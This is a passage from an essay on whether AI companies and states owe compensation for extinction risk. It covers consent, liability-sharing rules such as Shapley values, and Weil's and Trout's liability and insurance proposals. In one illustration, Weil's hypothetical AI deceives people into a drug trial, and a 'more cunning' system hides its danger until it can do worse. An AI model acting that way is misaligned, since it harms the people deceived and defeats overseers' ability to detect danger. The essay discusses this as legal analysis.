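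Using a chatbot isn't like that. No AI company has told its customers that subscribing counts as accepting a risk of extinction. A person who avoids AI products altogether gives up their benefits and remains exposed, so she has no way to opt out of the risk. The translator may have subscribed only because her clients now expect faster work. Other people use AI without choosing to, when it answers a web search or helps a hospital read a scan.

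The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. These results help explain why someone might use AI and oppose it. A person can gain from a product she would rather nobody had built, just as a commuter who wants fewer cars on the road may still drive to work.

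Use of AI matters more under Sven Ove Hansson's theory. In 2003 he proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them benefit from the roads, so they have little to complain about. The translator benefits from AI, so Hansson's exception comes closer to covering her than to covering Jeb. But a few companies impose nearly all the risk and take much of the profit, which makes it hard to call the system fair. Translating contracts faster is also a small benefit next to a serious chance of death.

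Some people's use of AI also doesn't weaken the claims of people who don't use it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, about a tenth of humanity, and the number has probably grown since. Even if twice as many people now use some chatbot, more than six billion do not. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 27% of adults in the United States said in March 2026 that they had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. The tacit consent argument therefore doesn't reduce Jeb's claim or the girl's. It doesn't reduce the shopkeeper's either, unless he uses AI, which would put him in the translator's position. At most, a company could subtract from the translator's claim what the product has been worth to her.

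### Voters

The teacher in Ohio had more influence than the translator. In 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, so a careful voter could have known that Trump would loosen the rules. But neither main candidate proposed to stop the development of superintelligence. A vote for either was also a vote on taxes, immigration and abortion, so it is weak evidence of what the voter thought about AI.

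Voters who fear extinction don't seem to vote on it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This is more likely because their votes could do little about the danger than because they had accepted it. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News poll in which voters trusted neither party to handle AI, and in the later AP-NORC poll few people thought that either party had an advantage. Sanders has complained that the public has had "virtually no input" into AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. If candidates start to run for and against his bill, voters will have a clearer alternative, and a vote against it will be better evidence of what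 they accept.

Even then, an election could authorise the risk only for the people it represents. About 77 million people voted for Trump in 2024, which is less than 1% of those exposed. The teacher may have voted for his opponent. Living in a democracy gives her a reason to obey its laws after losing and to pay her part of its debts through taxes, but it doesn't mean she consented to a policy she voted against. The shopkeeper in Chengdu had no vote that could change his government, the girl is too young to vote, and the translator can't vote in American elections. Only someone who knowingly voted for a faster race has a weaker claim to compensation on this ground, and that voter had no right to accept the risk for Jeb or the girl.

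### A bet worth taking

A company that can't show people agreed to the risk might argue that they would have agreed, because the gamble is in their interest. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, because they can't ask her and almost anyone in her condition would say yes. But a surgeon can't use the same argument to operate on a conscious patient who refuses. Most adults exposed to the risk can answer, and many of them say no in the polls.

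The argument fits young children better, since adults have to judge their interests for them. Let *y* be the years a person can expect to live without AI, *g* the years that AI adds if it goes well, and *p* the chance that it kills everyone immediately. If only length of life counts, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − *p*)(*y* + *g*) is greater than *y*, or when *g* is greater than *py* / (1 − *p*). At a 10% risk, AI would have to add about eleven months for a man of 80 with eight years left. For the girl, with perhaps 70 years left, it would have to add almost eight years, and she would gain them only if the new medicine reached her village.

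The girl should also compare the gamble with safer ways of getting the same benefits. Suppose AI would add 30 years to the life of everyone still alive when the benefits arrive, and waiting 15 years would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%. The girl can expect about 90 more years if the companies race and 98 if they wait. The man of 80 can expect about 34 if they race and only eight if they wait, since he will probably die first. He might still prefer to wait for his grandchildren's sake, but on narrow self-interest he would choose the race and she would choose to wait. Humanity therefore has no single answer that a company could treat as its hypothetical consent.

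Surveys only partly support this pattern. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about AI than people over 60. But in the Future of Life Institute's survey, older people were more cautious about superhuman AI, so evidently many of them weren't thinking only of their own remaining years.

Contractualists also don't require anyone's actual agreement. They ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. According to Endörfer, Kumar thinks that a principle allowing air travel can satisfy Jeb if it requires airlines to take due care and gives anyone hurt by debris a claim to compensation. Nobody could pay compensation after an extinction, so a comparable principle for AI would have to require payment beforehand. Hypothetical consent could therefore justify taking the risk without removing the duty to compensate people for it. Claims would be weakest for the old and the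 sick who can expect treatment, and strongest for the young and anyone the benefits won't reach.

### Whether a public can be blamed

Even if consent doesn't cancel most claims, companies might ask the public to share the cost of compensation because it bought their products, voted and didn't intervene. That treats the public as a group that can act. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents, with their own aims, judgments and procedures for acting on them. Such a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally important choice, can assess the options and controls which one it takes. Companies and states usually meet these conditions.

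The majority opinions of a public can be inconsistent even when each member's opinions are consistent, as an example based on research into group judgment shows. Three voters agree that their country should stop building superintelligence if, and only if, it is dangerous and rival countries would stop too. Ann thinks both things are true, so she wants to stop. Bill thinks it is dangerous but that rivals would carry on. Carla thinks rivals would stop but that there is no danger. Two of the three believe it is dangerous and two believe rivals would stop, yet two want to continue, which contradicts the rule all three accept. A cabinet with that result would have to work out a coherent policy, but a public can do so only through its government. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans want to slow AI down and that most think their country must develop it faster than China.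 A treaty might satisfy both wishes, but the government would have to sign it.

Some philosophers think that a group of strangers can deserve blame for failing to act. In 1970 Virginia Held described passengers in an underground carriage who watch one man kill another, although a few of them together could easily stop him. Held thought that such a group could be to blame when any reasonable person would see what had to be done, and sometimes for failing to organise itself when the right action was unclear. The people exposed to AI are in a much harder position because they live in nearly 200 countries, disagree about the danger and have no simple way to stop it together. Held's argument applies more strongly to political parties, trade unions and large business customers, which already have a way to decide and act.

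Iris Marion Young argued that ordinary people can be responsible for an injustice without owing compensation for it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she separated liability, which falls on whoever caused a past wrong, from a responsibility shared by everyone who takes part in an unjust structure. Someone who buys a cheap shirt helps to sustain an industry that locks garment workers in factories, even though she did not lock them in herself. She owes it to the workers to join others in trying to change the industry. How much she should do depends on her power, how much she benefits, her interest in change and her ability to act with others. Young thought that the workers themselves could share this responsibility.

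On this account, the teacher and the translator should press for safer AI by voting, joining campaigns or refusing to buy from reckless companies. The shopkeeper may have less to do, since he could lose his freedom for protesting. Jeb and the girl hardly take part. None of these duties reduces what an AI company owes. Young's shared responsibility is a duty to change the structure, while compensation is a matter of liability, so a person can have this duty and still be owed compensation.

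In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum doubted that responsibility and fault could be kept so far apart. She argued that if I had a duty to act last year and did nothing, I am at fault this year. By that argument, a translator who knew the danger and ignored every chance to help might eventually owe a tiny share of the compensation for people such as Jeb and the girl. The company that built the system could not keep that money, and it would still owe the translator for her own exposure to the risk.

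## Dividing the debt among firms and states

If AI companies and governments both owe compensation for extinction risk, someone has to decide how much each owes. An advanced model needs researchers, investors, chips, data centres and official permission, and several companies are building such models. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, responsibility for even ordinary accidents may fall on the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the business that adapted it and the person who gave it a task. The law is even less settled across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is not.

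Each AI company can also argue that a rival would have built the same system anyway, and this may be true of every one of them. If a court accepted this defense from each company, none would owe the girl in Azerbaijan anything for a danger that several of them created. Courts dealt with similar problems in cases about asbestos and a pregnancy drug, although those claimants had already been harmed.

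### Which employer's dust

A claimant must usually pass the but-for test by showing that she would not have been harmed but for what the defendant did. The claimants in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002) could not do this. The workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after breathing asbestos dust at more than one workplace, and scientists could not tell whose dust was responsible. The House of Lords let the claimants sue any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham noted that otherwise an employer could escape every mesothelioma claim by hiring only people whom earlier employers had already exposed. An AI company would gain a similar immunity if it could avoid paying just because it had rivals.

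Four years later, in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords considered how much each employer should pay. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company, for about six months at another and later for himself. The first company was insolvent. The lower courts made the second pay for everything except a 20% deduction for Barker's own carelessness. The Lords held, by four votes to one, that the second company owed damages only in proportion to its share of the risk.

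Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if an employer is liable for creating a risk, then the risk is the damage, and a risk can be divided even though a cancer cannot. Someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one. He suggested dividing the damages by how long each employer exposed the worker to asbestos, with allowances for the intensity of the exposure and the type of asbestos. According to *Causality and Association* (2007), an Australian court had refused, for similar reasons, to make employers pay equal shares.

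This reasoning suits extinction risk because exposed people are claiming compensation for the risk itself. But Hoffmann insisted that the rule applied only to people who had developed the disease, so *Barker* offers a way to divide the debt but does not establish that anyone owes it. It is also unclear what measure would replace months of exposure. Regulators could measure the computing power each company uses for training, but a company might use a lot of it on a fairly safe system, or much less on a dangerous one.

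### Two hundred makers of one drug

At least 200 companies made DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that injured some of their daughters years later. The companies used the same formula, so a daughter usually couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a daughter in this position to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. A dissenting judge objected that she could win without proving that any defendant had probably caused her injury.

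Market share is a poor measure of responsibility for AI risk. Unlike DES pills, AI models are not interchangeable, so a company with hundreds of millions of customers may impose less risk than a laboratory that has never sold anything. A dangerous model that a company used only internally would have no market share.

The California judges also discussed *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), which may be more useful. Thirteen children injured by blasting caps sued six companies that made up almost the entire US industry. The companies followed the same safety standard and left some safety work to their trade association. The court thought the evidence could show that they jointly controlled the risk. It said joint liability might be fair for an industry of five or ten producers but not for one with countless small firms. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and four of them (Anthropic,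 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023.

People who carry out a dangerous plan together may each be liable for all the harm. The Sindell judges cited an earlier case in which a court held a participant in a drag race liable, and a claimant might say that AI companies are racing too. But the judges held that the drug companies in Sindell were following normal business practice when they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, and that this did not show a common plan. Drag racers agree to race, and a claimant would have to show that AI companies had a similar understanding and that each had encouraged the others to take the risk.

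### When one debtor cannot pay

Under several liability, each debtor owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one debtor, who must then try to recover the others' shares from them. In an example from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a victim who is 1% at fault loses $100,000, and a rich defendant who is also only 1% at fault may have to pay her the remaining $99,000.

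The rules differ most when there is an orphan share, which is a share owed by a party that is insolvent, gone or unidentifiable. Suppose three AI companies owe a claimant $400, $200 and $100, and the company that owes $400 is bankrupt. Under several liability, she collects $300 and loses the other $400. Under joint and several liability, she can still collect all $700 from the two solvent companies. If they divide the $400 in proportion to their own shares, they pay about $467 and $233 in total. Some American states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole debt only if it has most of the fault. In this example, only the bankrupt company has that much, so she would again collect $300.

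Market-share liability and the *Barker* rule both leave the orphan share with the victim. New York's highest court accepted in 1989 that some people injured by DES would therefore not recover their full damages. One of the men in the *Barker* appeals, Mr Patterson, had four employers. Two of them, which accounted for 83.22% of the time he was exposed, were insolvent, as were their insurers. If his damages had been £100,000 and the court had divided them by length of exposure, his family would have received £16,780.

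Parliament reversed this outcome for mesothelioma the same year. Under the *Compensation Act 2006*, each responsible employer is liable for the full amount and can then seek contributions from the others, normally according to length of exposure. The Act did not cover lung cancer, so when the Court of Appeal extended *Fairchild* to that disease in 2016, the claimant recovered only part of the damages, the At Work Partnership reported.

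Joint liability for extinction risk could help exposed people only if some of the debtors could pay, and a debt of hundreds of trillions of dollars would bankrupt every AI company. If governments were also jointly liable, claimants would pursue the richest one first. Its taxpayers would then bear the loss, and they might owe more for what a bankrupt foreign company did than for what their own government did.

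### Three firms, two kinds of risk

How fair each rule is depends partly on how the risks combine. Suppose three firms build different systems whose chances of killing everyone are 4%, 2% and 1%, and these risks are independent. Humanity survives only if all three systems turn out to be harmless, which has a probability of 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 93.14%. The combined risk is therefore about 6.86%, slightly less than the 7% total of the separate risks, because that total counts cases where more than one system is deadly more than once.

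Each firm's share of the debt can therefore be roughly proportional to its contribution to the risk. At $10 million per life, the firms together owe each exposed person about $686,000. Split 4:2:1, this comes to about $392,000, $196,000 and $98,000. Several liability seems fair here because each firm pays only for the risk it added.

But the risks may not be independent. Suppose all three firms use the same technique to control their systems, and it has a 5% chance of failing. If it fails, any one of the systems would kill everyone. The combined risk is then 5%, and it would still be 5% if any one firm dropped out, so under a but-for test none of them owes anything.

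Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss the same problem with two campers whose fires merge and burn down a lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither camper changed the outcome, but American courts hold both liable in such cases. Ferey and Dehez divide the compensation using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. They suppose that the parties join one at a time, and charge each party for the harm it adds when it joins. Each party's share is the average of its charges over all possible orders of joining.

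Three firms can join in six orders. Whoever comes first adds the whole 5% and the others add nothing. Each firm comes first in two of the six orders, so each owes a third. In general, let *v*(*S*) be the harm that a group *S* of *s* parties would cause without the others. Of *n* parties, party *i* owes

Σ [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)],

where the sum covers every group that includes *i*. For the independent risks of 4%, 2% and 1%, the formula gives 3.94, 1.95 and 0.97 percentage points, very close to the simple division.

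Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole harm, a party that never adds harm pays nothing, parties with the same effects pay the same, and each party owes the same total for two separate harms whether a court handles them together or apart. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) also recommends the rule for sharing credit, because comparing the world with and without each contributor gives strange results when several people contribute.

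Under the Shapley value, two of the three firms could also cut their combined share from two thirds to a half by merging, although the danger would be the same. If a fourth firm joins, the others' shares fall from a third to a quarter each. A new firm owes less the more firms there already are, so the rule does little to discourage the hundredth from entering. Joint liability would discourage it more, and it seems fairer here than for independent risks. Hoffmann defended joint liability by arguing that someone who causes a harm should not pay less because another person also caused it, and each of these firms would have created the whole risk by itself.

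### Permission and rivalry

If the three firms also need one state's permission, there are four parties, who can join in 24 orders. The state adds the 5% risk whenever at least one firm has joined before it, which happens in 18 of them. A firm adds the risk only if the state joins first and that firm joins second, which happens in two. So the state owes three quarters of the compensation and each firm owes one twelfth, whereas under the but-for test the state would owe all of it.

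Ferey and Dehez give a similar example in which 75 units of poison will kill the salmon in a pond. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each, so the fish die only if the first firm and at least one other take part. The first firm owes two thirds of the compensation and each of the others owes a sixth. A state that licenses two firms would likewise owe two thirds. Licensing a third firm would raise the state's share to three quarters and lower the firms' combined share from a third to a quarter.

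If two rival states each host one firm that could create the same risk, all four parties are in the same position, so each owes a quarter. A state's share falls from three quarters to one quarter, partly because it has a rival. The table also includes a supplier whose machines every firm needs, such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

| What creating the 5% risk requires | Each firm owes | All firms together | Each state owes |
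|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three firms | 33.3% | 100% | – |
| Any of three firms, plus one state's permission | 8.3% | 25% | 75% |
| Either of two rival states, plus its only firm | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Either of two rival states, plus any of its three firms | 5.6% | 33.6% | 33.2% |
| Any of three firms, plus one state's permission and one supplier's machines | 3.3% | 10% | 45% (the supplier also owes 45%) |

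A firm's share of the debt can range from a third to a thirtieth, even if it builds the same system in the same way, depending on whom we count and what we assume they could have prevented. Ferey and Dehez apply the formula to people accused of wrongful conduct, so someone has to judge who acted wrongly before using it. If a state has a duty to prevent the risk, its permission counts and it may owe most of the debt. If it has no such duty, it drops out of the calculation. The supplier also drops out if selling the machines was innocent. If both drop out, the three firms each owe a third.

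The shares also depend on the formula. *Responsibility and blame* proposes a different measure, under which a party has full responsibility if the harm depended directly on what it did, and less if other things would have had to change first. With one state and three firms, the state would score 1 and each firm a third. Scaled to add up to the whole debt, these scores mean that the state owes half, rather than the three quarters it owes under the Shapley value, and each firm owes a sixth. The Shapley value is still useful because it treats similar parties alike and requires people to state their assumptions, but its results are not measurements.

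### Fault, profit and wealth

Causal shares don't reflect how carefully each firm behaved. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, recommends dividing liability by causation first and then by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted version of the Shapley value does both. Suppose three firms have equal causal shares in a debt of $500,000 per person, but two of them ignored warnings that the third took seriously. If a court gives each careless firm twice the weight of the careful one, the careless firms owe $200,000 each and the careful one owes $100,000.

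In discrimination cases that involve certain automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between the developers of the AI system and the companies that deploy it, Nguyen and colleagues report. But people don't always assign fault consistently. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as a scam that used a cloned voice, and 36% put some of the blame on the AI system. When the researchers explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, many moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, even though they could have moved it to the company that deployed the system. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers counted. The cases involved everyday harms rather than threats of extinction, but the results are a reason not to let a jury set the percentages of fault without guidance.

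AI companies might also attribute part of the risk to background conditions, such as decades of published research and ever cheaper computing power. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) considers rules that reserve part of the responsibility for background risks. When two exposures cause a disease only in combination, one such rule assigns 30% to each and 40% to the background. If the AI companies' debt were divided this way, nobody would pay the background's share, so it would become an orphan share even if every company were solvent.

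Dividing the debt by profit would be easier, since companies already report their profits. But it would let off a reckless company that never made money and charge the most to the company with the best products, even if those products were safe. Profit is a better basis for deciding how much to recover from people who gained without doing wrong, such as a teacher whose pension fund holds AI shares.

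Wealth has even less to do with who caused the risk. The Sindell court said that manufacturers could bear the cost better than patients because they could insure against it and spread it across their customers. But in 1988 the same court rejected joint liability for DES, objecting that it would make a company's liability depend on its "financial ability" to pay. Both points seem right. A company's wealth doesn't show that it created more of the risk, but it is a reasonable basis for dividing an orphan share (the part owed by parties that can't pay or can't be identified), because otherwise the loss falls on people who imposed no risk. So causal shares are the best starting point, with adjustments for fault.

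### The rival who would have done it

An AI company that builds a dangerous system is responsible for the risk from that system, even if someone else would have built it had the company stopped. The excuse that a rival would have built it is weakest when the rival never did. If a burglar steals a television that another burglar was waiting to steal, the one who took it owes the owner all the compensation, because the other didn't commit the theft.

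The plea is harder to answer when the rivals are actually building the same thing. Tomlin (2022) illustrates this with the murder of Julius Caesar. If five people stabbed him at once, he would have died even if any one of them had held back, so no single attacker appears to have harmed him. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, all five attackers did wrong, and so did three firms that would each have created the same 5% risk.

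Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do. He defended act consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He also distinguished, in roughly the usual sense of these terms, an act's objective rightness, which depends on what actually happens, from its subjective rightness, which depends on what the person had reason to believe.

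If Parfit's later view is correct, the plea is stronger but still incomplete, because a company rarely knows what its rivals will do. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that others will create the 5% risk anyway. By going ahead, it raises the expected risk from 4% to 5%, adding one percentage point, or $100,000 per exposed person. If three companies reason this way and each pays for the point it expected to add, together they pay for only three of the five points.

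Even if the plea justifies building the system, the company may still owe compensation, as the shipowner did when his captain rightly stayed at the dock in the storm. The plea also depends on comparing the girl's prospects with those she would have if the company's rivals endangered her anyway. If the company and its rivals may all use that comparison, she gets nothing from any of them, which is a good reason to compare her prospects with those she would have if none of them imposed the risk.

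*Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's earlier view for a different reason, arguing that intentions separate right from wrong in these cases and also affect how much compensation a person may owe. A company that joined the AI race to make AI safer could then owe less than one that joined for the money. This distinction is hard to apply because almost every AI company says it is trying to make AI safe, and many people in the industry probably want both safety and money.

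### Credit for making others safer

It is easier to check what a company achieved. If its system is safer than its rivals' systems, the Shapley value already lowers its share. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all three firms' systems are deadly, and a further 4% chance that only the two rivals' systems are. The three firms split the one percentage point equally, and the two rivals split the other four. The careful firm owes a third of a point, or about $33,000 per exposed person, while each rival owes about $233,000. Complying with existing rules would not by itself lower a firm's share, since the *Sindell* judges noted that following government standards does not excuse a manufacturer that would otherwise be liable.

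A company might do more good by making its rivals safer. Suppose three firms would each create the same 5% risk. Then one invents a safety technique, all three adopt it, and the risk falls to 3%. An equal division would charge each firm one percentage point, so the inventor would gain no more from the technique than its rivals. The Shapley value credits the inventor for the reduction, so each rival owes 1.67 points and the inventor owes minus a third of a point. Together, the rivals would pay roughly $333,000 for each exposed person, with $300,000 going to that person and $33,000 to the inventor.

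Most people would probably object to paying a company that had helped to endanger them, and a court could instead reduce the company's debt to zero. Even this reduction would require evidence that rivals adopted the company's safety technique and would not have found it themselves. If the company argues that others would have built its dangerous system anyway, it has little ground to object when rivals argue that they would have invented its safety technique too.

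The company would also have to subtract any risk it added by speeding up the race. If its arrival made its competitors hurry and raised the risk from 5% to 7%, a safety technique that brought the risk back down to 5% would leave exposed people no better off than before the company existed.

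## Making risk imposers pay before a catastrophe

No court would exist after human extinction, so anyone who wants AI companies to pay for that risk has to collect the money while people are still alive. Ordinary lawsuits would also fail to recover full damages for catastrophes far smaller than extinction. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the damages come to $10 trillion, which would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any insurance it could plausibly buy.

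A company that can't pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and the threat of larger damages doesn't deter it. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and an accident that killed 100,000 people would result in damages of that amount. The shareholders would lose everything, but they would lose no more if the accident killed eight billion. Liability therefore gives the company no financial reason to keep the smaller accident from becoming the larger one.

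### Suing over a near miss

Weil, a law professor, proposes that when a company's AI system causes a smaller harm, courts should charge the company for the catastrophes it risked. His proposal has three parts, which he set out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Weil starts with strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. Under negligence law, a claimant has to show that the developer neglected some reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury. Courts apply this test narrowly. They ask whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a company should have built a dangerous AI system at all. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm without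 a court deciding that question. The owner of a pet tiger is liable if it bites someone, however good the cage was, and Weil would apply the same rule to the most advanced AI systems.

The second part is punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the claimant's loss. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement for a "warning shot", an accident which shows that the company also ran the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse, and the company couldn't have known beforehand which kind it had built.

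Weil would make developers buy liability insurance before they train or release a dangerous system. More capable systems would need more cover. A founder who thinks the danger is imaginary would then have to convince an insurer of that. Weil would also divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

### What the near miss would cost

Suppose a reasonable person who knew what the drug company knew would have put the chance of killing a million people at one in 10,000, and the chance of extinction at one in a million. Weil uses these odds as an illustration in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview about the proposal. At $10 million per life the smaller catastrophe adds $1 billion of expected harm and extinction adds $82 billion, so the uninsurable risk, *N*, is $83 billion. The punitive damages for one claimant are

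*N* × (*c* / *C*) × (*e* / *E*).

Here *c* is the claimant's loss, and *C* is all the harm that the company should have expected to cause and that courts could compensate. The elasticity *e* measures how much preventing her kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and *E* is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

Let *C* be $50 million, half from deceiving patients and half from ordinary dosage errors. A precaution that halved the deception would also halve the uninsurable risk, which gives an elasticity of 1. A precaution that halved the dosage errors would cut the uninsurable risk by a tenth, which gives an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. A deceived patient with $1 million of injuries would then collect about $2.8 billion in punitive damages, and a patient who received the wrong dose would collect about $550 million for the same injuries. The awards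 total $83 billion.

The formula divides by expected harm because a warning shot may never happen. If the injuries had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, *C* would be $5 million and the awards would total $830 billion. The company would then have a one-in-ten chance of paying ten times as much, so its expected bill would still be $83 billion.

A company that prevented half the injuries but left the catastrophic risk unchanged would still owe the same $83 billion, spread over fewer cases. But if it prevented all the small accidents, it would pay nothing, however dangerous its system remained. This incentive is awkward because people often discover that a system is dangerous through small accidents.

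Expert witnesses could estimate *N* using tests of whether a system could cause a given catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. The experts would disagree, and juries would sometimes get *N* badly wrong. Weil told AXRP that this matters less than it seems, because a company deciding whether to take a risk responds to the payment it expects on average. Juries' errors are tolerable if they aren't consistently too high or too low.

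The proposal also works only if there are enough warning shots. Weil explains that if 1,000 occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the most a company could insure, but only ten times that amount if ten occur. He assumed a limit of $1 trillion in his paper, although he said in the interview that existing policies stop at around $10 billion. If extinction is valued at $82,000 trillion, covering it would require 82,000 warning shots per catastrophe even at the higher limit. A company whose system carried a 1% extinction risk would therefore have to expect 820 warning shots, each costing it $1 trillion.

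The method can therefore price a one-in-a-million risk of extinction but not the risks that many AI researchers report. If the risk were 1%, the first award would bankrupt the company. That prospect might well stop a cautious company from building the system, but it gives a company that goes ahead no reason to prefer a 1% risk to a 20% one. Weil accepts that if warning shots are rare, governments may need to approve systems before release.

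### Trout's objections

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that Weil's awards would be allowed under the US Constitution, which forbids taking property without due process of law. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Under that standard, the deceived patient would get about $9 million instead of $2.8 billion. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and nearly all of Weil's $83 billion is for danger to such people. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not these constitutional limits.

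Trout also thinks that accidents closely related to an uninsurable catastrophe may be hard to find, and that courts would improvise their estimates. Companies would then get an unreliable signal about what to fix, and might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Weil's point about averages only partly answers this. Averages work well for a company that faces hundreds of small claims, but a company that expects one enormous trial has a strong reason to spend heavily on winning it.

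Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. His best argument against waiting for regulators is that nobody yet knows which precautions would make these systems safe. A rule can require only known precautions, but a company that has to pay for the harm has a reason to look for better ones or to delay.

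### Insurance on the nuclear model

Trout's own starting point is nuclear power. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for AI disasters and for accidents that could easily have become disasters. Their liability would be exclusive, so nobody could sue their suppliers or customers instead. It would also be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance up to the cap. US nuclear operators have worked under a similar system since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

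Trout argues that a limit on liability can increase the money available for compensation, though it appears to favor the industry. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a limit set well above its wealth and backed by insurance would raise that amount. He thinks that raising the limit far beyond about $200 billion would make companies reduce their activity rather than take more care. Weil objects that a limit makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes. At $10 million per life, $200 billion covers 20,000 deaths, and a company would owe nothing for any deaths beyond that.

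Trout expects much of the benefit to come from the insurers' inspections. Nuclear operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once showed a power company's board the warnings that the company's executives had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or rewarded paperwork instead of safety. Trout now favours an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that the main AI developers jointly own. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gives him an interest in the question, though he says the company did not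 fund the research.

A deeper problem with private insurance is that a perfectly rational insurer would charge for the risk of every AI disaster except extinction. Insurers base premiums on the claims they may have to pay, and they would never have to pay a claim for extinction.

### The government as insurer

For risks too large for private insurers, Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort. Companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would pay it a fee for each training run, based on the risk. He criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators for similar protection, because officials charged a fixed rate per unit of each plant's maximum power, so running a plant more safely didn't lower the fee.

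The AI fee would depend on regular surveys of experts, including the developers themselves. Developers know the most about their systems but gain from understating the danger, so the government might leave out a company's own estimates when setting that company's fee. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and experts earn a reward if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts say a risk is above 1%, but the average prediction was that 15% would say so, those who gave that answer earn a reward. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do, so each expert should expect others to underestimate how common her honest opinion is. The method encourages honest answers, but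 the experts could all be honest and still be wrong about the risk.

At American values of a statistical life, the fee for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be $82 billion. For a 1% risk it would be $820 trillion, which no company could pay, so the fee would amount to a ban. Unlike Weil's damages, the fee would be due before training began and would not depend on a warning shot. If the surveys are roughly right, this makes it the better way to price extinction risk.

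Trout's proposal is much less attractive as compensation. Trout would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many backers. The government would add nothing if one developer gave a project $4 million, but would add $12 million if four developers gave $1 million each. Everyone would benefit from good safety research, including the girl in Azerbaijan, but the payments would go to the industry that endangered her. Trout also concedes that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof against extinction.

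### Charging rivals, investors and an industry

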